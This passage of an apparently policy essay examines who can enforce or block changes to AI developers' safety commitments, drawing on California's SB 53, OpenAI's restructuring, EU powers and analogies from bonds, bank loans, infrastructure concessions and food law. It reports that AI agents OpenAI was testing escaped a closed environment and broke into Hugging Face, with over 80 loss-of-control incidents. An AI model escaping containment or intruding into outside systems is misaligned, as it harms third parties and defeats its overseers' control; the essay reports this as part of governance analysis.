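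The outsider has the same leverage over a self-serving amendment, and in that case the year's delay protects the public. Blocking is less of a problem for a developer that only wants to add a safeguard, because it can usually keep the old one too. Blocking does the most harm when the old requirement conflicts with the new one or takes up staff and money that the new one needs.

Members of the public can rarely start a legal dispute over an AI safety commitment, because contract law generally lets only the parties to a promise and the people they meant to benefit sue over it.

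### The disputes over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's attempt to change its corporate structure shows the difference between an outsider whose consent a company needs and one who can only sue. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. It later put its business into a for-profit subsidiary, and in 2024 it planned to free that business from the nonprofit's control. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had to satisfy those of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

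In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, accepted a revised plan that October. According to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), his office had spent a year and a half investigating the two plans and negotiating with the company. It obtained concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. This was renegotiation in the strict sense, because OpenAI needed the consent of Bonta, who could have sued to stop the plan.

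Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who now runs the rival developer xAI, had less success. He sued OpenAI, claiming it had deceived him by taking his money and then abandoning its nonprofit mission. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it in October. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported the following May that a jury had rejected the suit because Musk had waited too long to file it, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise. The case may still have hindered the company, since the newspaper expected the suit's failure to make it easier for OpenAI to sell shares to the public.

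Groups with no legal power of their own have asked Bonta to use his. After the verdict, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked him to investigate a possible conflict of interest in an OpenAI contract and to compel the company to produce documents. A coalition letter publicised by the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, asked him to check whether OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, was keeping the commitments it had made in the settlement. Bonta could refuse both requests, so although OpenAI's promises were enforceable, their force depended on whether one elected official chose to pursue them.

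### Mistaken, self-interested and slow enforcers

An enforcer can easily misjudge the risk when the company holds most of the evidence, and may then block a good amendment or approve a bad one. Even METR, with weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, could not determine whether the company had crossed its research threshold. An attorney general usually has much less evidence. In a lawsuit against OpenAI over a hacking incident, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

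If that is accurate, OpenAI's secrecy made the state more likely to misunderstand the problem and ask for the wrong remedy. More technical staff would help only if they could see the evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing California's frontier AI law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

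A well-informed enforcer may have aims other than safety. A rival can gain from the delay a lawsuit causes, so it has a reason to sue even if it expects to lose. For example, the Sacramento Bee (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had accused Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg of working together to undermine a competitor. OpenAI had an interest in presenting its critics this way. A rival's motive doesn't make its claim false, and a rival may be better than a regulator at spotting a breach.

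Public officials also have interests other than safety. OpenAI's promise to remain in California probably helps the state's economy, but it doesn't obviously make the company's models safer. Bonta may have obtained it without weakening the other terms. But an official could accept weaker safety terms in exchange for jobs or tax revenue, and outsiders who see only the final agreement would have trouble detecting the trade.

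A slow review can do damage even when the enforcer reaches the right answer. Anthropic revised its new Responsible Scaling Policy four times in less than five months in 2026. OpenAI's restructuring took a year and a half to review, and four consecutive reviews of that length would take six years. Changing a threshold is simpler than reorganising a company, so reviewing it would probably take much less time. But OpenAI released three major models or previews between June and September 2026, so even a three-month review could have ended after the models it concerned were out of date.

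A slow enforcer can also leave the public exposed. If the developer may apply an amendment during the review, a bad one does harm before anyone reverses it. Suspending every amendment until the review ends avoids this but also delays the good ones.

### Who can act now

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand runs to more than 50 pages and also covers the companies' safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

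Deception law is a poor tool for stopping an amendment, because it requires a mismatch between what a company claims and what it does, and a company that openly withdraws a promise removes the mismatch. The FTC has sometimes gone further. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, of unfairly applying a revised privacy policy to information that customers had provided under the old one. The FTC might argue similarly if an AI company sold a product by promising a safeguard and then removed it. That argument fits a pause commitment less well, because most of the people a pause would protect aren't customers.

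California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and only the attorney general can seek fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A developer may amend its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The state can therefore punish a company that violates its framework or hides a change, but it can't veto a change the company announces.

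Bonta has used older and broader laws in the most serious case so far. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about how carefully it ran such tests and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

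Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the practices, any profits from them, the return of improperly obtained money, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer instead.

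For OpenAI, the orders could matter more than the fines. If a judge required particular testing safeguards, OpenAI would have to ask the court to change the order before dropping them, rather than just rewriting a policy. The state could oppose the request even if the change were a technical improvement. OpenAI could face such orders in several states, and might then need permission from several courts to make one change. Boone reports that at least eight other states were already suing it over harm to ChatGPT users. A complaint by the Florida Department of Legal Affairs asks a court to forbid some of OpenAI's practices in that state and to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

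New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027. The state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, for example when a developer makes false statements or fails to file a required report. Illinois has also passed a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

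The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give the office their safety frameworks. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand information, test a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can amend its framework without approval, but if the office finds the new version inadequate, the developer may have to restore what it removed or stop selling the model in Europe.

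| Enforcer | What it can seek | Can it stop an announced amendment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTC | Documents, testimony, orders against deceptive or unfair practices | Usually not |
| California attorney general, under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| California attorney general, under unfair competition and nuisance law | Court orders, fines, repayment, profits | Yes, if a court has ordered the practice that the company wants to change |
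| New York attorney general, under the RAISE Act | Fines, from 2027 | Not through fines alone |
| EU AI Office | Information, access to models, changes, withdrawal from the market, large fines | In effect, by rejecting the new terms afterwards |
| California and Delaware attorneys general, as supervisors of charities | Conditions on changes to the charity's assets or control | Yes, but only at OpenAI and only on those matters |
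| A rival or donor | Whatever a court grants on that person's own claim | Only if a judge suspends the change |

### What has happened to complaints under SB 53

Outsiders have at least twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had violated the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In September the Midas Project alleged at least three violations that year.

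The September accusation concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four risks (cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the reports on the three major releases that followed. OpenAI had assessed the later ones under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied.

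By early December, California had not announced any action under SB 53 over either accusation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which may be one reason. The title page of the state's November complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws. The complaint does accuse OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies, so a broken safety promise may still count against the company in court.

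The lack of action is hard to interpret. The law is less than a year old, and the attorney general may be looking into the accusations without having said so, or may have concluded that OpenAI did nothing wrong. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says that his office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

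*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* noted in 2025 that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation of a developer's own framework. If a court agreed with the Midas Project, it might count three releases without tiers as three violations, with a maximum fine of $3 million. It might instead count a missing tier for each of four risks in each release, making twelve violations and a maximum fine of $12 million.

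So far, there is no sign that SB 53 has blocked a sensible amendment, and no public case in which it has forced a developer to keep a promise.

### Whether enforceable promises make companies promise less

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by making a weaker one. SB 53 makes this possible because developers write most of the rules they must then follow. "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini. A lawyer who expects the state to enforce a framework has good reason to replace "we will pause" with "we may consider pausing", because it is hard to prove that a company failed to consider something.

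Existing frameworks contain this kind of language. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the 12 developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. The frameworks often didn't make clear who would make the final decision or who could veto it. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" that people would interpret differently. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

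But fear of enforcement is a weak explanation for this vague wording. The study appeared in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and several of the frameworks were written when no law required them. Some companies may have anticipated the law, and all of them already had to worry about misleading customers or investors. However, a company that wants to stay free to release its models would choose vague wording even if no one could sue.

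Developers may also have an innocent reason to keep discretion. A developer that does not know which safeguard will work cannot honestly promise a specific one, and the study acknowledges that discretion may be practical given this technical uncertainty. A better test would compare the same companies' frameworks before and after they became enforceable, and compare those changes with changes at developers that the law does not cover. As a starting point, the study calculates that a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54 percent. If those practices start to disappear from the frameworks of developers that SB 53 covers but survive elsewhere, there will be much better evidence that enforcement discourages strong promises.

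Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This separation raises a similar suspicion, because the company could use it to keep its more ambitious promises in the document that is harder to enforce. If the pause commitment was never in the compliance framework, Anthropic could remove it from the Responsible Scaling Policy without changing what SB 53 required of it.

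Again, there are other explanations. A law may require contents and definitions that make little sense in a policy written mainly for staff and the AI safety community. Keeping the documents apart also lets a company try an ambitious goal without asking lawyers whether failure would be a violation, and the public may benefit from the attempt. SB 53 also didn't start the rewrite that removed the pause, since Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite about seven months before the governor signed the law.

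Some enforcers can still act on the voluntary document after the documents are split. If Anthropic described a safeguard in its Responsible Scaling Policy and did not use it, the FTC or a state could call the description deceptive. A company can lower that risk by saying less about its safety work, but that would make the work harder for outsiders to check. Laws that require publication discourage this, because failing to publish can also be a violation.

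OpenAI's two frameworks fit the theory less well. The newer one, written for regulators, covers loss of control, but the older one does not, according to the Midas Project. They probably differ because the European code of practice requires signatories to address all four risks in the newer framework. A developer has less room to promise little when a law specifies what its framework must cover. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI made the broader promise and then did not keep it, which is a failure enforcement is meant to prevent.

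The fines are probably too small to have much effect on drafting. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 24 minutes. A company might reasonably ignore a fine of that size if a looser framework would annoy its staff or customers. Bad publicity, a court order or a European fine based on revenue would give it a much stronger reason to be careful about what it promised.

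Companies sometimes seek stricter duties. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a month earlier and had a reputation to repair. A stricter law would also bind its rivals, unlike a stricter promise of its own. A company can therefore sincerely support tougher rules for everyone and still write its own framework as loosely as the law allows.

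### What outsiders add

Supporters of outside enforcement can reply that accepting all these drawbacks is better than letting a company judge its own revisions, because without an outsider the company could drop a sound promise when it becomes expensive. Staff, customers and the press have some influence, but they did not stop Anthropic from removing its pause commitment.

Legal power apparently helped California's attorney general, who had received only redacted documents and blog posts, learn of dozens of incidents at OpenAI that the public had not heard about. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. The two figures may partly reflect different ways of counting, and a court has not yet tested the state's account.

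This kind of power to demand information delays very few honest amendments. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 partly for this reason. They warn that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own safeguards while public bodies check their claims. This approach works well against a company that hides what it is doing.

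A rule against concealment does much less to stop a company from weakening a promise openly. Anthropic removed its pause commitment openly, so such a rule would not have prevented the removal. Anyone who thinks the removal was a mistake and wants to prevent another would have to give an outsider the power to refuse such changes. An outsider with that power could also have made Anthropic keep its old, counterproductive testing schedule.

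## Evidence from other promises that were hard to change

Outsiders have not had the power to refuse changes to AI safety commitments for long enough for researchers to know its effects. People have held similar powers for decades in finance, infrastructure, food safety and environmental law, where researchers have studied how often promises changed, how long the changes took and who gained from them.

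### Bonds that a few creditors can block

A company or government that sells bonds borrows from many investors at once. If it cannot repay in full, the investors as a group may do better by accepting less than by forcing it into default. But each investor does best by insisting on full payment while the others accept less. Bond traders call an investor who refuses such a deal a holdout.

American law gives holdouts a strong position. Under the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, a majority of the holders of a company's publicly issued bonds cannot vote to reduce what the company owes the rest. A company in trouble must instead ask investors to swap their bonds for new ones worth less, and any investor can decline. Congress wanted to stop insiders and their favoured creditors from using private deals to take value from other bondholders, as they had during the Depression.

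Successful swaps are much cheaper than bankruptcy, according to figures that Bratton and Levitin (2018) collect in *The New Bond Workouts*. A swap costs 0.6 to 2.5 percent of the company's assets, while bankruptcy's direct costs average about 6.5 percent and its indirect costs are probably higher. From 1984 to 2009, bondholders recovered about 51 cents on the dollar in swaps and 38 cents in other defaults. Part of that gap may exist because companies that attempt swaps are in less trouble to begin with.

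Bratton and Levitin found that the market had adapted to the law, costly as it looks. Swaps rose from 10 percent of defaults in 1984–2007 to 29 percent in 2008–2013, partly because companies began making offers only to large institutions. Bankruptcy also became quicker. In a "prepackaged" bankruptcy, creditors vote before the company files, and a majority of a class can bind the rest if it holds at least two-thirds of the class's debt. These cases cost only slightly more than swaps, and they grew from 3 percent of public companies' bankruptcy filings in 1990 to 33 percent in 2012. Rigid bonds became tolerable partly because a court could change their terms, whereas a developer that made an irrevocable safety commitment would have no such court unless someone created one.

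Investors also seem to value some of the rigidity. Bratton and Levitin examined bonds that companies sell only to institutions, which the 1939 law does not cover. Many of the contracts broadly followed the law's restrictions anyway, with some changes to the details. Bratton and Levitin still cautiously favour repealing the ban on majority votes, as long as courts revive an old duty of good faith between creditors to prevent abuses.

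Governments cannot go to a bankruptcy court, so a creditor who holds out can do them more damage. Argentina defaulted in 2001 and in 2005 offered its creditors new bonds, which meant an average loss for them of about 75 percent. Holders of nearly 20 percent of the debt refused (Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch 2020, *Restructuring sovereign bonds*). Some of them sued in New York, where a judge barred Argentina from paying the creditors who had accepted the deal until it paid the holdouts in full.

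In February 2016 Argentina agreed to pay its four largest remaining holdout creditors $4.65 billion, or 75 percent of what the courts had awarded them (Fortune, 2016, *Argentina Has Finally Settled Its 14-Year Debt Battle*). One fund, NML Capital, received $2.28 billion on an investment of about $177 million, nearly 13 times its money, according to the highly critical *How Hedge Funds Held Argentina for Ransom*. Cruces and Samples (2016), in *Settling Sovereign Debt's "Trial of the Century"*, had warned that settling with one group would expose Argentina to the next as long as the court's orders stood. Argentina was still settling with the last holders in July 2026, when one of them received $67 million on a claim of more than $94 million (Guthrie, 2026, *Duane Morris and Quinn Emanuel Secure Settlements for Holdouts*).

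Argentina is an extreme case. Fang and colleagues studied 23 government restructurings between 1994 and 2015, covering 418 bonds, and in most of them more than 90 percent of creditors accepted the first offer. Creditors refused more often when the offer was worse. Bonds with losses 25 percentage points larger had holdout rates about 9 points higher. The power to refuse rewarded funds that bought cheap bonds in order to sue, but it also put some pressure on governments to offer better terms.

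The usual remedy is a collective action clause, which lets a large majority of bondholders bind the rest. Fang and colleagues found that bonds with these clauses had holdout rates 10 to 20 percentage points lower than comparable bonds without them. How the votes are counted also matters a lot. In 2012 Greece's parliament changed Greek law so that the holders of 53 government bonds would vote together, and participation rose from 82.5 percent to 100 percent. For Greece's foreign-law bonds with such clauses, holders voted on each bond separately. More than half of these bonds fell short of the required majority, which left €6.4 billion in the hands of holdouts.

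When the holders of each bond vote separately, an investor can buy a veto cheaply. If a deal needs approval from holders of 75 percent of a bond, an investor who owns slightly more than 25 percent can block it. That takes about $125 million of a $500 million bond, but $1.25 billion of a $5 billion one. The same problem could arise if several states and the European Union each had to approve a change to a developer's framework. Majority voting within each body would help little, because a company's opponents would need to win over only one body to block the change.

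Some creditors may want a rescue to fail. An investor who has bought insurance against default might get 75 cents on the dollar from a debt swap, but 100 cents from the insurer if the company goes bankrupt. Bratton and Levitin cite one study in which participation in swaps was 29 percentage points lower when investors could insure the company's debt, and another that found no difference. An AI company with a say over a rival's commitments would have a similar reason to refuse a sensible change.

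### Bank loans that lenders keep revising

Bank loans restrict borrowers tightly, but banks and borrowers often change the terms. A typical agreement limits what a corporate borrower may buy, sell or pay to shareholders. It usually also contains financial covenants, which are promises to keep measures such as the ratio of debt to earnings within set limits. If the borrower breaks one, the bank can demand early repayment.

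In *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, Roberts and Sufi (2009) followed 1,000 loan agreements that American public companies signed between 1996 and 2005. The parties changed the amount, interest rate or length of 75 percent of the loans before they were due, and of over 90 percent of the loans longer than a year. The first change came after 538 days on average, less than halfway through the loan's planned life. It was usually large, with the length changing by an average of 2.1 years on loans meant to last 3.3 years.

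Fewer than 18 percent of these renegotiations were connected to a broken covenant or a missed payment. More often, the parties had learned something new about the borrower's finances, or the wider economy had changed. This suggests that even well-informed parties with money at stake write terms that go out of date in a year or two. But not every revision corrected a mistake, since a borrower with a better offer from another bank could demand a lower rate even if the old one had been reasonable.

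Requiring many lenders to agree did not seem to prevent changes. The average loan had between eight and nine lenders, and changes to the interest rate or repayment date often needed all of them to agree. Roberts and Sufi found that the number of lenders had little to do with whether a loan was renegotiated. Lenders probably agree easily because they mostly share the same goal of being repaid, and because borrowers pay them a fee for almost every amendment.

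Roberts (2011) argues in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* that borrowers accept strict terms because they can renegotiate them later. In the company filings Roberts studied, the typical loan changed five times, or about once every nine months. If AI developers behave like borrowers, they might accept stricter commitments when someone has the power to waive them. This partly answers the worry that companies will promise less once outsiders can enforce their promises.

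How well loan covenants compare with AI safety commitments depends on who can waive them. A bank sees the borrower's accounts and loses its own money if it relaxes a covenant unwisely, so it has the knowledge and the motive to decide well. A regulator that waived an AI safeguard would usually know much less than the company and would not bear most of the harm from a mistake, so giving it the same discretion would not make it as careful as a bank.

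### Infrastructure contracts that companies expected to change

Easy renegotiation did much more harm in Latin America and the Caribbean, where governments in the 1980s and 1990s hired private companies to run water systems, roads, ports and power networks. Under these contracts, called concessions, a company ran the service for a fixed period, often 15 to 30 years, and collected payments from users. Companies usually competed for the contract, for example by offering to charge customers the least.

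*Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) covers more than 1,000 contracts from 1985 to 2000. The parties renegotiated 30 percent of all the contracts, 55 percent of those in transport, and 74 percent of those in water and sanitation. Renegotiation came an average of only 2.2 years after the award, and 1.6 years in water.

The prospect of renegotiation could undermine competitive bidding. Suppose an efficient company can supply water for $1.00 a cubic metre, while a less efficient one needs $1.10. The efficient company bids $1.00. The other bids $0.95 because it expects to persuade the government to allow $1.20 once it is running the system and hard to replace. It wins, and customers end up paying $1.20 to the less efficient company. Guasch warns that the winner of such auctions will often be the bidder most skilled at renegotiating.

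The results of the renegotiations are consistent with this. Companies alone asked for 61 percent of them and governments alone for 26 percent. Prices rose in 62 percent of cases and fell in 19 percent. In 69 percent of cases, the company got more time to make investments it had promised. Customers generally lost, and they were not included in the talks between the company and the government.

Guasch considers some renegotiations legitimate. No contract can anticipate everything over 30 years, and currency crises in Mexico, Brazil and Argentina hurt companies that had borrowed in dollars but earned local currency. Governments also behaved opportunistically, for instance by cancelling agreed price rises before an election. But renegotiation rates varied greatly with how governments wrote and supervised the contracts.

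| Feature of the concession | Share renegotiated |
| --- | --- |
| A regulator existed | 17 percent |
| No regulator existed | 61 percent |
| Contract set performance targets | 18 percent |
| Contract required particular investments | 70 percent |
| Rules were in a law | 17 percent |
| Rules were only in the contract | 40 percent |
| Government negotiated with one company (excluding telecoms) | 8 percent |
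| Companies bid against each other (excluding telecoms) | 46 percent |

These simple comparisons do not isolate the effect of each feature. For example, governments awarded most energy concessions without bidding, but energy companies also had more competitors, which made it harder for them to threaten to leave. That may account for part of the gap in the last two rows. Another explanation, from Guasch, is that companies that negotiated without rival bidders got such generous initial terms that they had less reason to ask for more.

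An AI developer could gain from an ambitious promise much as a company gained from a low bid. The promise might attract staff and customers or persuade legislators to wait, and the developer could rewrite it after getting those benefits. A rival that promised only what it expected to do would look less responsible. Developers can do this because they can rewrite their promises, but nobody has measured how often they do.

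Guasch recommends making renegotiation harder without forbidding it. Contracts should list the events that justify a change and normally rule out a price review for at least five years. A company that asks for a change could pay a substantial fee, which the government would refund if it agreed to the change. Independent experts could help assess the request, and the government should explain the result to the public. Five years would be far too long to wait for AI, but a refundable fee would work however fast AI changed, provided it was large enough to matter to the company.

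### A food-safety rule that outlasted its science

The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to American food law in 1958, is a clear example of a threshold that stayed fixed while measurement improved. It forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Its supporters reasoned that scientists could not identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, and that a regulator with discretion would give in to industry.

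In the 1950s chemists could typically detect substances in food at around one part per million. Later instruments found some of them at one part per billion, and sometimes at much less. Laboratories also began feeding animals large doses of many more chemicals, which identified more carcinogens. As a result, the Delaney Clause, which had originally caught obvious hazards, came to apply to risks too small to matter. The FDA had put the lifetime cancer risks of two dyes at no more than one in 9 million and one in 19 billion. In 1987 a federal appeals court held in *Public Citizen v. Young* that the agency still could not approve them, because the version of the clause that covers dyes made no exception for trivial risks.

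The rule could make food less safe. It applied to pesticide residues that became concentrated in processed food, but regulators could weigh risks against benefits for residues on raw food. They might therefore have to reject a new pesticide that carried a tiny cancer risk while farmers kept using an older, more dangerous one. The National Research Council described this problem in a 1987 report subtitled *The Delaney Paradox*.

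How long it took to change the rule depended on who wanted the change. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. Consumers protested, and Congress suspended the ban within months. It kept renewing the suspension until scientists concluded that the tumours arose in a way that did not apply to people. Pesticides had no similar public support. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks on their own authority, but a court stopped them in 1992. Congress finally replaced the zero-tolerance rule for pesticide residues in 1996, 38 years after the Delaney clause became law, and no member voted against the change.

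Congress never fixed the rule for additives and dyes. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because it caused cancer in male rats, through a mechanism that the agency said does not occur in humans. The agency had banned the dye in cosmetics on similar grounds in 1990. The dye stayed in food for another 35 years despite an apparently absolute rule, because someone still had to apply the rule. Even a commitment with no exceptions can have little effect if its enforcer is slow.

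The clause's mistakes were mostly false alarms, and many did little harm because manufacturers could often find another dye. An unnecessary pause in AI development would be more like losing the only sweetener on the market, and there would be strong pressure to suspend the whole rule.

### Lawsuits over environmental review in California

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) of 1970 requires state and local agencies to study the effects of any project that may significantly affect the environment, and to reduce those effects where feasible, before approving it. Almost anyone with an interest in the outcome can sue if the study seems inadequate, and a judge can halt the project until the agency corrects the study.

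The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) has stopped projects that would probably have helped the environment. In 2006 a judge barred San Francisco from carrying out its bicycle plan because the city had not studied the plan's effects on traffic and parking. The city could not paint most of the new bike lanes until it completed a full review, and the last restrictions ended only in 2010. The plaintiffs could enforce the law whether or not their aims matched its purpose. Neighbours, unions and business rivals have used CEQA suits to seek concessions that had little to do with the environment.

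People disagree about how common such cases are. A 2016 study by BAE Urban Economics for the Rose Foundation, which funds environmental groups, counted an average of 195 CEQA suits a year since 2002 and found that fewer than one in 100 projects that required a review ended up in court. But in 2015 the law firm Holland & Knight, which represents developers, found that about 80 percent of the suits over construction concerned sites in already developed areas, where building usually does less environmental harm than on open land. A later analysis by Jennifer Hernandez, a lawyer at the firm, found that suits filed in 2020 challenged plans for about 48,000 homes, nearly half as many as California builds in a year.

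Both sets of figures can be right. A few suits can affect many homes if opponents choose the biggest projects, and a challenge to a plan does not mean that all the homes in it will be lost. The number of suits is a poor measure of the law's harm or benefit. It leaves out the projects that developers abandoned or made smaller because they feared a suit, which neither side can easily count. It also leaves out the damage that agencies avoided because they knew someone might sue.

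Legislators have moved quickly when a case embarrassed them, but general reform has been much slower. In March 2022, a court order threatened to make the University of California, Berkeley, enrol thousands fewer students because it had not properly studied the effects of its growth. The legislature changed the law within two weeks. It did not exempt most new housing in developed urban areas from the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) until 2025, 55 years after the act passed.

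If members of the public could enforce AI safety commitments in the same way, there might also be few suits. But a developer would still have to plan as if any amendment might be challenged in court, and might put off a useful one. California's frontier AI law avoids this by leaving enforcement to the attorney general.

### Savers who chose their own restrictions

Economists have also tested binding promises in randomised trials, which isolate their effects better than histories of laws and contracts can. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2005) worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 customers an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only attraction, and 202 people (28 percent) opened one.

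After a year, the average savings of everyone offered the account had risen by 411 pesos more than the control group's, an increase of 81 percentage points relative to their earlier savings. If the offer affected only the people who accepted it, their savings rose by about 1,450 pesos on average.

The average includes many people who failed to save. Half of those who opened an account never made another deposit. Of the 62 people who had locked up their money until they reached a target amount, only six reached it within the year (John 2018, *When Commitment Fails*). The others could not get their money back until they had saved more.

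John then tested a stricter promise with 913 people in the same region. Half were offered an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty for missing them. Savers chose the penalty themselves, and it went to charity. A quarter were offered an account like the earlier one, which only restricted withdrawals.

| | Regular deposits with a penalty | Restricted withdrawals |
| --- | --- | --- |
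| Accepted the offer | 27 percent | 42 percent |
| Average rise in savings among all those offered it | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Did not follow through | 55 percent broke the plan | 79 percent made no further deposit |

The stricter account raised average savings almost three times as much. John notes that this fits Amador and colleagues' case for a minimum level of saving. But more than half of the people who opened one broke their plan and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Most of the rest completed their plans. More than half of those who broke their plan did so immediately after opening the account, so they paid the penalty and gained almost nothing.

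Bad luck is unlikely to explain so many early failures. John suggests that many people chose penalties too small to change their behaviour but large enough to hurt. Savers who seemed more aware of their own weakness were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less often. However, breaking a plan does not always leave a person worse off. In an earlier trial with smokers, 66 percent of those who staked money on quitting failed the test, but the offer still raised the quit rate by 3 percentage points.

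A developer that designs its own commitment may make the same mistake. A small fine would not stop a large company from releasing a valuable model, but the company would still spend time and money on lawyers and paperwork. The trials also suggest that a voluntary promise is not a reliable sign of self-control, since some of the people who signed up most readily had misjudged themselves. Unlike a saver, a company has many people who can check its plans before it signs, although they may share its optimism.

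### Limits of the comparison with AI

AI changes faster than anything these promises governed. Of these promises, bank loans were revised most often, about every nine months, while Anthropic revised its new policy four times in less than five months. If an AI rule took as long to fix as the pesticide rule did, the models it was written for would be long out of use by then. Speed also makes mistakes harder to recognise, because there may be only one or two models near a threshold before the next generation arrives, whereas lenders can learn from thousands of similar loans.

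The worst harms from AI would also be irreversible. A bank that wrongly waives a covenant can lose no more than it lent, and Argentina could still pay its creditors 15 years late. No later payment would make up for a pandemic that began with an unsafe model. The success of flexible bank loans is therefore weak evidence for making AI safeguards easy to waive. The record of rigid rules may also make rigidity look safer than it would be for AI. California could repair its housing law after decades of delay, but there might be no chance to repair a rule that had let a reckless developer take the lead.

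Finally, most of the people at risk from AI are not parties to the promises. Banks and bondholders are deciding about their own money, so a change they agree to probably suits them. The public is closer to the position of Latin American water companies' customers, who paid the higher prices after other people negotiated the terms. A developer and a regulator could also quickly agree on an amendment that suited them both but left everyone else in more danger. Frequent, friendly renegotiation is a good sign in bank lending, but in AI it could mean that nobody in the negotiations represents the people who would be harmed.

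## Commitments that depend on rivals, evidence or independent approval

A developer can avoid some renegotiation by including an escape clause, a term that releases the developer from its commitment when a stated condition holds. A good clause ends a mistaken commitment without a dispute over permission, while leaving a sound one in force. But someone has to decide whether the condition holds, and the clause fails if that person is badly informed or has a stake in the answer.

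| Condition | Example | Who decides that it holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals' conduct | "We will pause unless a rival releases a similar model without safeguards" | Usually the developer, with incomplete information about the rival |
| Evidence | "We will keep this filter until laboratory trials show that it is unnecessary" | Whoever interprets the trials, often the developer |
| Independent approval | "We will not weaken this filter unless an outside reviewer agrees" | The reviewer |

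### What developers have written about rivals

In 2023, METR, which helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, suggested an exception for rivals' conduct. It wanted to keep careful developers from slowing down while careless ones rushed ahead. Several developers later wrote their own exceptions.

| Source | Condition | What the developer may or must do | Terms attached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
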